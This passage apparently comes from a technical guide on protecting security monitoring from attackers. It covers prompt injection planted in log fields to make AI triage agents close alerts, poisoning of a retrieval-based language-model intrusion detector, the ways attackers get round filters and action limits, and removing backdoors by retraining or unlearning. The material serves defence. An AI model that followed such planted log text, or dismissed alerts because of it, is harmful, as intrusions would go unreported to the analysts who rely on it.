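The process produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel system. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

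In tests without an attacker, AIOpsShield barely changed how often the Flash agent succeeded. The agent attempted 12 tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. However, the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and the agent didn't need text written by outsiders to diagnose either.

An agent that investigates intrusions often needs the text an attacker wrote. In an SQL injection attack, for example, the attacker puts database commands into a web request, so replacing the request's contents with a label would remove the main evidence. A team could first run a conventional detector on the original request and add its result to the label, as in "Request#12, resembles SQL injection". The agent would then have information about the attack without receiving the attacker's words.

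AIOpsShield can also miss an input if a software update adds a form that the team never tested, or if a record has too little structure for a template. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage here because they can read the application's code, but the team has to repeat the setup whenever the application changes. The defence doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the agent's tools or its other sources of information.

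AIOpsShield also assumes that the hosts are not compromised. The marker reveals only the fields that outsiders can reach through the public interface. In the example company, an attacker who controls one of the 20 compromised hosts can write a false explanation into any field, including an error code that AIOpsShield treats as trusted. The team could replace all free text from every host, but that would leave the agent with little information.

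### Poisoning the cases a model looks up

Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model similar past cases along with each new record. The intrusion detector by Apurba and colleagues keeps 2,000 labelled descriptions of network flows, 200 for each of ten classes. For each new flow, it retrieves the five most similar descriptions, and a small language model, Mistral-7B, uses them to classify the flow.

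An attacker who can add to this knowledge base, for instance through a shared threat feed, can insert descriptions of attacks labeled "benign". The detector will retrieve them when it examines a later attack of the same kind. The poison takes effect as soon as it enters the knowledge base, so delaying retraining gives no protection unless the team also delays additions to the knowledge base.

The defence gives each retrieved description three penalties and moves suspicious ones down the ranking. One penalty is for low similarity to the new flow, and another is for text that resembles an instruction. The most important compares the description's label with its position among the known classes:

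penalty = (distance to the labelled class − distance to the nearest class) / distance to the labelled class

Suppose a description labelled "benign" lies 8 units from the centre of the benign class but 2 from the centre of the exploits. The penalty is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The system multiplies the sum of the penalties by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the description's ranking score.

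The researchers tested it on about 500 flows, with three random seeds. The table gives macro-averaged F1.

| Poison added, relative to the knowledge base | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The paper reports that the defence "recovers" 57 per cent of clean performance at the highest level of poisoning, but the undefended system kept about 62 per cent. At poisoning levels of 5 per cent and above, the defence made no difference or made detection slightly worse, probably because it also pushed useful descriptions out of the top five. The gains at lower levels are smaller than the variation between runs. These results therefore give no good reason to use the defence against poisoning.

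The detector was also weak before any attack. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.678 on the same flows. In a separate test, the five retrieved descriptions included the correct class only 19 per cent of the time, whereas five chosen at random would include it about 41 per cent of the time. The retrieved descriptions were probably near-copies, so they added little independent evidence. The detector also took about 1.9 seconds per flow, so one machine would need 22 days to process the example company's million daily records. A team could therefore use such a system only on records that another detector had already flagged.

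Apurba and colleagues also planted instructions in a retrieved description. When the model received only that description, the instructions changed its verdict to benign in 35 to 55 per cent of cases. When it also received four clean descriptions, they did so in 0.6 to 2.4 per cent. Adding one or two mislabelled descriptions to the knowledge base had no measurable effect. Retrieving several cases may therefore protect the model better than the penalties do, as long as the attacker can't supply most of them.

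An attacker who knows about the label check could choose mislabelled descriptions that lie close to the centre of the benign class. The researchers didn't test this. They also calculated the class centres from clean data, and centres calculated from a knowledge base the attacker had already poisoned would be unreliable.

### Four defences on one log line

Suppose the company's web server produces this record, in which a description in parentheses stands in for the attacker's text:

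> 03:12, web-04, 400 failed logins, user "(sentence claiming that this is an approved test)", from 203.0.113.7

There was no approved test. The attacker wants the agent to close the alert.

| Defence | Effect on this record | What an attacker who knows the defence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter suspicious text | Blocks the record if the sentence looks like an attack | Reword the sentence until it passes |
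| Replace untrusted fields | The agent receives "User#12" instead of the sentence | Find an input without a template, or take over a host |
| Require a second source | The agent finds no such test in the company's schedule | Alter the schedule, or attack during a real test |
| Limit the agent's actions | The agent can recommend closing the alert but not close it | Mislead the analyst, or misuse an action the agent is allowed to take |

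Filtering is the least reliable defence against an attacker who prepares for it. In the AIOps study, Microsoft's and Meta's prompt-injection detectors caught none of the false explanations, and a research detector caught 15 per cent. Shah found that Google's filter caught none of the 32 planted commands and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same text outside a log. He also cites research by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who adapted to eight defences got past all of them.

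A filter did much better in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), catching 189 of 200 hostile inputs and wrongly blocking one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the hostile inputs came from public collections of prompts meant to make models misbehave, placed in log formats. A quiet claim about an approved test is a different problem, because a real log or ticket might contain the same words.

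Many attacks still succeed when the model is told which fields are untrusted. When Pandey and Bhujang did this, the success rate of false authority claims fell from 68 to 15 per cent in classification. But in summaries, text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict still succeeded 75 per cent of the time, down from 96. Their strongest defence, which also restricted the model to fixed answers, reduced average success across all tests from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. They used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and artificial logs, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

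A second source can corroborate a record only if the attacker can't write to it, as with separate vantage points. A second language model reviewing the same record doesn't meet this condition, because it receives the same false claim. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for closing alerts. One agent states its decision, another challenges it, and dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than keeping it open. For the web server's record, that evidence should include an entry in the test schedule with the right time and source address.

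Limiting the agent's actions works even when an attacker has misled the model. Koutidis and colleagues let their agent choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user account. Separate software checks the details and writes the command. *PocketAgents* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a file fixed in advance limits the damage a misled model can do.

The agent can still choose the wrong item from the list. In a live test with 54 alerts, Koutidis and colleagues' agent proposed 41 actions, all of which waited for human approval. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the attacker's address. One was to stop a process but named the wrong target, which the software would have rejected. In the other four, the agent chose to block an address when it should have disabled a misused account. The researchers count these four as contained because blocking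 an address is a permitted action, but the intruder could have kept using the account from another address. An attacker could also trick the agent into blocking a customer, because a customer's address passes the same format check.

A list that covers only repairs doesn't protect the alert about the failed logins, because the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. The team should also require approval for closing an alert. The analyst who approves it should see both the agent's summary and the original record, with the outsider's text clearly marked. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests without defences, the text imitating a final verdict caused 96 per cent of summaries to omit the attack, play it down or conclude that no action was needed, though none explicitly labelled the attack benign.

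## Operating with untrusted hosts and recovering afterwards

Responders to an alert have to decide how far to trust the host that sent the records, often without knowing for certain whether it is compromised. If they classify hosts only as good or bad, they have to either keep trusting a suspicious laptop or cut it off on weak evidence. A third state between good and bad avoids this choice.

| State | May its data enter training? | May it raise an alert about itself? | May it clear itself? | May it accuse another host? |
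|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes, after the holdback | Yes | Yes, for minor alerts | Yes, but a second source must agree before anyone isolates the other host |
| Doubtful | No, the team stores it separately | Yes | No | Only as a lead to check in network or login records |
| Untrusted | No | Yes, as evidence for investigators | No | No |

A host "clears itself" when the team closes an alert about it, or trusts it again, because of the host's own telemetry.

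Normal-looking telemetry should not clear a host that may be compromised, because an attacker who controls the host can fake it, but suspicious telemetry should still count against the host. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laptop is compromised. Suppose also that an uncompromised laptop sends a day of unremarkable telemetry 99 per cent of the time, and a compromised one does so 95 per cent of the time because the attacker removes most of the evidence. After an unremarkable day, the chance that the laptop is compromised falls only to 9.6 per cent. After a suspicious day, it rises to 36 per cent. Thirty unremarkable days don't count as thirty separate pieces of evidence, since the same attacker may have edited all of them.

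A compromised host's false report about itself takes up some of an analyst's time, but a false report about another host is more dangerous because it lets the attacker choose which machine the team investigates or disconnects.

### Moving a host from one state to another

A trusted host becomes doubtful if it stops sending heartbeats while still producing network traffic, if its records differ from the network's by more than usual, or if it fails attestation. It also becomes doubtful if someone has signed in to it with an account the attacker is known to have used elsewhere.

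A doubtful host becomes untrusted when a source it can't write to confirms the suspicion. For example, network equipment may show it contacting the server that controlled other compromised laptops. A doubtful host becomes trusted again only if outside evidence explains the problem, for example by showing that a network switch failed. The team should set a deadline of perhaps a week, after which it rebuilds any host whose problem it still can't explain.

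An untrusted host becomes trusted only after the team has reinstalled it from a clean copy and replaced its keys and passwords. Its old records stay out of the detector's training data.

An attacker could also try to make honest hosts look doubtful. If 300 of the example company's honest hosts become doubtful while the 20 compromised ones stay trusted, the attacker's share of the training data rises from 2 to 2.9 per cent (20/700). A sudden increase in doubtful hosts is therefore a reason to postpone the next release.

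These states are a working rule based on what an attacker could gain, not the result of an experiment.

### Detecting attacks without host telemetry

The team can still watch doubtful and untrusted hosts through the network and the login service, but it loses some detections.

| Activity | On network and login data alone |
|---|---|
| Password guessing against the login service | Still detectable |
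| Sign-in from an unusual machine | Still detectable |
| One laptop connecting to many others | Detectable if the connections cross monitored equipment |
| Laptop sending 12 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address | Volume and address visible, but usually not the program responsible |
| Word processor starting a command shell | Lost |
| Program encrypting the laptop's own disk | Lost |

A detector trained on both host and network features may not work when the host features are missing. The team should train a smaller detector on network and login data beforehand and replay the full detector's test attacks against it. If the full detector catches all 300 attacks and the smaller one catches 190, losing host telemetry would reduce coverage to about 63 per cent of those attacks.

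Fixed rules can make up for some of the loss, and an attacker can't poison them because they don't learn from data. For an untrusted laptop, the network could block connections to other laptops, the login service could refuse administrator accounts, and transferring more than one gigabyte in a day could raise an alert. These rules interfere with legitimate work, so the team should lift them once it has rebuilt the laptop.

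Analysts need to know when coverage has shrunk, because an unobserved host can be attacked without producing an alert. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and permissions. If the company with 1,000 hosts had this gap, it would be collecting from 99.8 per cent of its hosts but only 83 per cent of its directory servers. A coverage notice should therefore list the roles of the unobserved hosts and the kinds of attack the team can no longer detect. For example, it could read "No alerts. Program activity not visible on 60 laptops and 2 directory servers since 03:00."

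### Limits on automatic isolation

Some companies use security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software to respond to alerts without waiting for an analyst. The software follows prepared playbooks and can quarantine a host, block traffic or revoke a password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may misclassify normal behaviour as an incident, isolate systems and disrupt services. The centre considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

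If one alert is enough to isolate a host, an intruder who forges alerts from the login service could isolate every host within minutes. Even if two vantage points must both flag a host, the 20 or so hosts isolated each day could include the payroll server.

An hourly limit slows this down. With a limit of 10, an attack that starts at midnight can still disconnect 80 hosts by eight in the morning, so the team also needs a daily limit, such as 30. Once the software reaches either limit, it should pass further cases to a person. If it ignored them, the attacker could use up the limit with false alerts and then carry out the real intrusion.

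The team should also keep a list of protected systems that software is not allowed to disconnect, such as directory servers, the telemetry collector, backup servers and machines that control physical equipment. An intruder may try to hide on one of these, so alerts about them should go immediately to someone on call.

Large actions need human approval. According to NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), an incident response policy usually specifies which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and an organisation's leaders may decide whether to shut down or rebuild critical services. The company should name these people and their deputies in advance, because an attack may come at night. The person approving an isolation should see which source produced each alert, because if all 400 alerts came from the login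 service, that service may be the problem. The same limits should apply to isolations proposed by a language-model agent.

Strict limits on automated isolation can also help an attacker. If ransomware reaches 200 laptops in twenty minutes, software that is allowed to isolate only ten an hour will leave 190 connected. For such cases, the team can approve in advance one broad but easily reversed action, such as blocking file sharing between laptops. If an attacker triggered that action with false alerts, it would do much less damage than disconnecting every laptop.

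The numbers in these examples are not experimental results. A team can choose its own limits by replaying a year of past alerts and counting how many justified isolations each limit would have delayed.

### Repairing the detector in order

After an intrusion, the team has to repair the detector as well as the hosts.

| Step | What the team does | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Date the compromise | Finds the earliest plausible day on which the attacker controlled a host | Practice |
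| 2. Find affected models | Lists every model trained on data from that day onwards, and every model that depends on one of these | Official guidance and practice |
| 3. Restore the safe state | Puts the last unaffected version back into service | Practice |
| 4. Retrain | Trains a new version without the affected data | Experiments, mostly on images and text |
| 5. Score again | Runs stored telemetry through the restored and retrained versions | Practice |

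The safe state has to come before retraining if the team uses the current detector to filter its training data. Otherwise, the poisoned detector would filter the data used to train its replacement.

The team should date the compromise from records the attacker couldn't change, such as the network's record of the first connection to the attacker's server. If a break-in appears only in the host's own log, the attacker may have faked the entry later.

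Looking for a sudden change in the detector can also give a date that is too late. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies abroad, offers the rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a poor test for gradual poisoning, because the attacker who raised the accepted data volume by 2 per cent a week caused no abrupt change.

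The team can also work backwards from a record that the detector wrongly accepted. *Delta-Influence* (2024) finds poisoned data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular prediction. If the most influential records came from a laptop three weeks before the supposed date of the break-in, the team should investigate that laptop and reconsider the date.

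### Finding every affected model

To find the affected models, the team needs a lineage record of the data and earlier models that went into each model. The NSA recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger of data changes. Before each training run, the software should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team should stop training and audit the whole database.

The signature, like a sealed log, doesn't show that the data were true when they arrived. For recovery, the list of training records saved with each version must also include each record's host and date.

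This search will miss models affected indirectly. The NSA warns that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any models built on those. In the example company, the poisoned detector may have:

- filtered the training data for a later version;
- supplied labels for a separate classifier;
- produced the scores from which software calculated a threshold or scale.

Deleting the laptops' records is not enough to repair any of these. The team has to repeat the filtering, labelling or calculation with a safe version. If the company contributed to a shared detector, it also has to tell the other members which training rounds were affected.

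### A timeline with weekly releases

Suppose the company releases a new detector on days 7, 14, 21 and so on. Each release uses all the data available up to that day, except data still in the holdback. An attacker takes over the 20 laptops on day 35, and the team discovers this on day 60.

Without a holdback, the release on day 35 contains some of the attacker's records, so by day 60 an affected detector has been in service for 25 days. A 14-day holdback delays data from day 35 until the release on day 49, which reduces exposure to 11 days.

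| Event | No holdback | 14-day holdback |
|---|---|---|
| First affected release | Day 35 | Day 49 |
| Affected releases by day 60 | 4 | 2 |
| Exposure by day 60 | 25 days | 11 days |
| Last unaffected release | Day 28 | Day 42 |
| Newest data in that release | Day 28 | Day 28 |

The last row shows that the holdback delays the attacker's records but doesn't make the safe state any more recent. With or without the holdback, the team restores a detector whose newest data are 32 days old.

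The exposure figures cover only the time when poisoned training data affected the detector. The attacker has controlled the laptops for 25 days in both cases and could have falsified their telemetry from the first day.

Preparation partly determines how long the restored version stays in service. NIST advises organisations to keep procedures for important processes they may need in an emergency, such as redeploying their main login platform. The team should have a similar procedure for restoring the detector, rehearse it, and record how long it takes.

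### If the start date is wrong by three weeks

Suppose the takeover happened on day 14, but the team still believes it was day 35. The table also includes a 28-day holdback.

| Holdback | First affected release if the takeover was on day 35 | Exposure | First affected release if it was on day 14 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 35 | 25 days | Day 14 | 46 days |
| 14 days | Day 49 | 11 days | Day 28 | 32 days |
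| 28 days | None by day 60 | 0 days | Day 42 | 18 days |

The versions the team believes are safe are now poisoned too. Without a holdback, the team restores the release from day 28, and with a 14-day holdback it restores the one from day 42. Both contain the laptops' records from days 14 to 28. With a 28-day holdback, the team would conclude that the detector in service was unaffected and restore nothing, even though that detector contains the same poisoned data. The safe releases are actually those from day 7 without a holdback, day 21 with a 14-day holdback and day 35 with a 28-day holdback, since none of them uses data from after day 7.

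Retraining would not correct the mistake. If the team has no holdback and deletes the laptops' records from day 35 onwards, it removes 25 of the 46 affected days and leaves 21. If the attacker sent poison at a steady rate, the team removes only about 54 per cent of it.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when a developer finds only part of the poison. In one test, they added a small white pattern to some training images and mislabelled them. With 1 per cent of the training data manipulated, retraining did not remove the harm even when 80 per cent of the manipulated images had been identified. The 80 per cent figure comes from images and may not apply to telemetry, but poisoned records that a developer misses would harm a retrained detector in the same way.

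They also tested a method that weakens the model parameters most important to the poison already found. It removed the white-pattern backdoor even when only 10 per cent of the manipulated images had been identified. However, it reduced accuracy on other images and failed completely when the manipulation swapped the labels of two classes. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) adapted this method and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

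Dating the takeover too early does less harm than dating it too late. If the team chooses day 14 but the takeover was on day 35, it discards three weeks of good data from the laptops and restores a detector that is three weeks older than necessary. This causes more false alarms, but it doesn't leave the detector poisoned, as choosing too late a date could. The team should therefore use the earliest plausible date, even if a later one is more likely.

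### Retraining only part of the detector

Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular training records from a model without fully retraining it. Exact methods produce a model that those records never influenced. Approximate methods adjust the existing model and may leave some of their influence behind.

An exact method called SISA trains a separate model on each group of records, as partition voting does. If all the bad records are in one group, the team retrains only that group's model. The team can also add each group's data in stages and save the model before each stage, then repeat only the stages from the first bad record onwards. If the stages are in date order, the team can restart from the last saved model trained only on data from before the takeover.

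Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, adapted SISA to XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. They planted a backdoor in 0.01 per cent of the training data, or about 69 records in the IoT-23 dataset and 224 in GeNIS. The table gives their results with five groups and one stage per group.

| Measure | IoT-23 | GeNIS |
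|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, one model trained on everything | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Backdoor success after full retraining | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Backdoor success, five groups combined, before removal | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Backdoor success, five groups combined, after removal | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Time for full retraining | 5.3 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Time to retrain the affected group | 2.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

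In the affected group's own model, removal reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 1.0 per cent on IoT-23 and 1.6 per cent on GeNIS. The combined detector hardly responded to the trigger even before removal, because the four clean models outweighed the backdoored one.

However, the researchers deliberately put all the poisoned records in one group. If they had distributed 69 poisoned records at random, the records would almost certainly have reached all five groups, and every model would have needed retraining. A company can avoid this by assigning each host to a fixed group. With 50 groups, 20 compromised hosts would fall into about 17 of them, so the team would retrain about a third of the models.

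Full retraining took a few seconds in these tests. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, retraining on a month of the company's telemetry (30 million records) would take between one and four minutes. For a detector of this kind, the team might as well retrain everything. Partial retraining is more useful for large neural networks, which can take days to train.

### Adjusting a model that has already learned the poison

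Approximate unlearning methods are much less reliable than full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight of them on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training. None matched full retraining across the different kinds of poisoning.

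Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. In one test, poisoning had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6 per cent. The simplest repair method, further training on the remaining clean data, raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that full retraining achieved. But this method typically failed to remove targeted poisoning, which makes a model misclassify only chosen inputs. A team that checked only accuracy could therefore return a poisoned detector to service.

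Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why further training on clean data may not repair a poisoned model. Poisoned records move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a short repair may not be enough. They also seem to move it in directions that clean records hardly affect, so training on clean records doesn't move it back. Tests on simpler models supported both explanations. The NSA similarly advises that adding clean data to outnumber the poison works only during training, not on an already trained model.

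Other results favour full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the poisoning attack. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to slow unlearning, which would lengthen recovery. Whichever method the team uses, it should repeat the release tests and include the attack the poison was meant to hide.

### Scoring the stored telemetry again

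The affected detector may have missed other intrusions, so the team should run the stored telemetry through the restored version, and then through the retrained one. Twenty-five days of telemetry contain 25 million records, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 250,000 false alerts, far more than the analysts could read.

The analysts should start with records that the affected version accepted and the restored version flags. If these make up 0.1 per cent of the total, there are 25,000 of them, and about 500 come from the 20 compromised laptops if the records are spread evenly across hosts. The analysts can read those 500 first, then the records from hosts that the laptops contacted. The search should also cover network and login data, because rescoring can't recover records that the attacker deleted or falsified on the laptops.

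The team should start rescoring from well before the supposed date of the takeover. If it rescored only from day 35, it would miss an intrusion that began on day 14. The restored version might also miss the early signs, because it may have learned from the attacker's first records. A much older version, such as the release from day 7, will raise more false alarms but could flag a connection to the attacker's server on day 14. The team would then have to correct the start date and repeat the later steps, beginning with the list of affected models.
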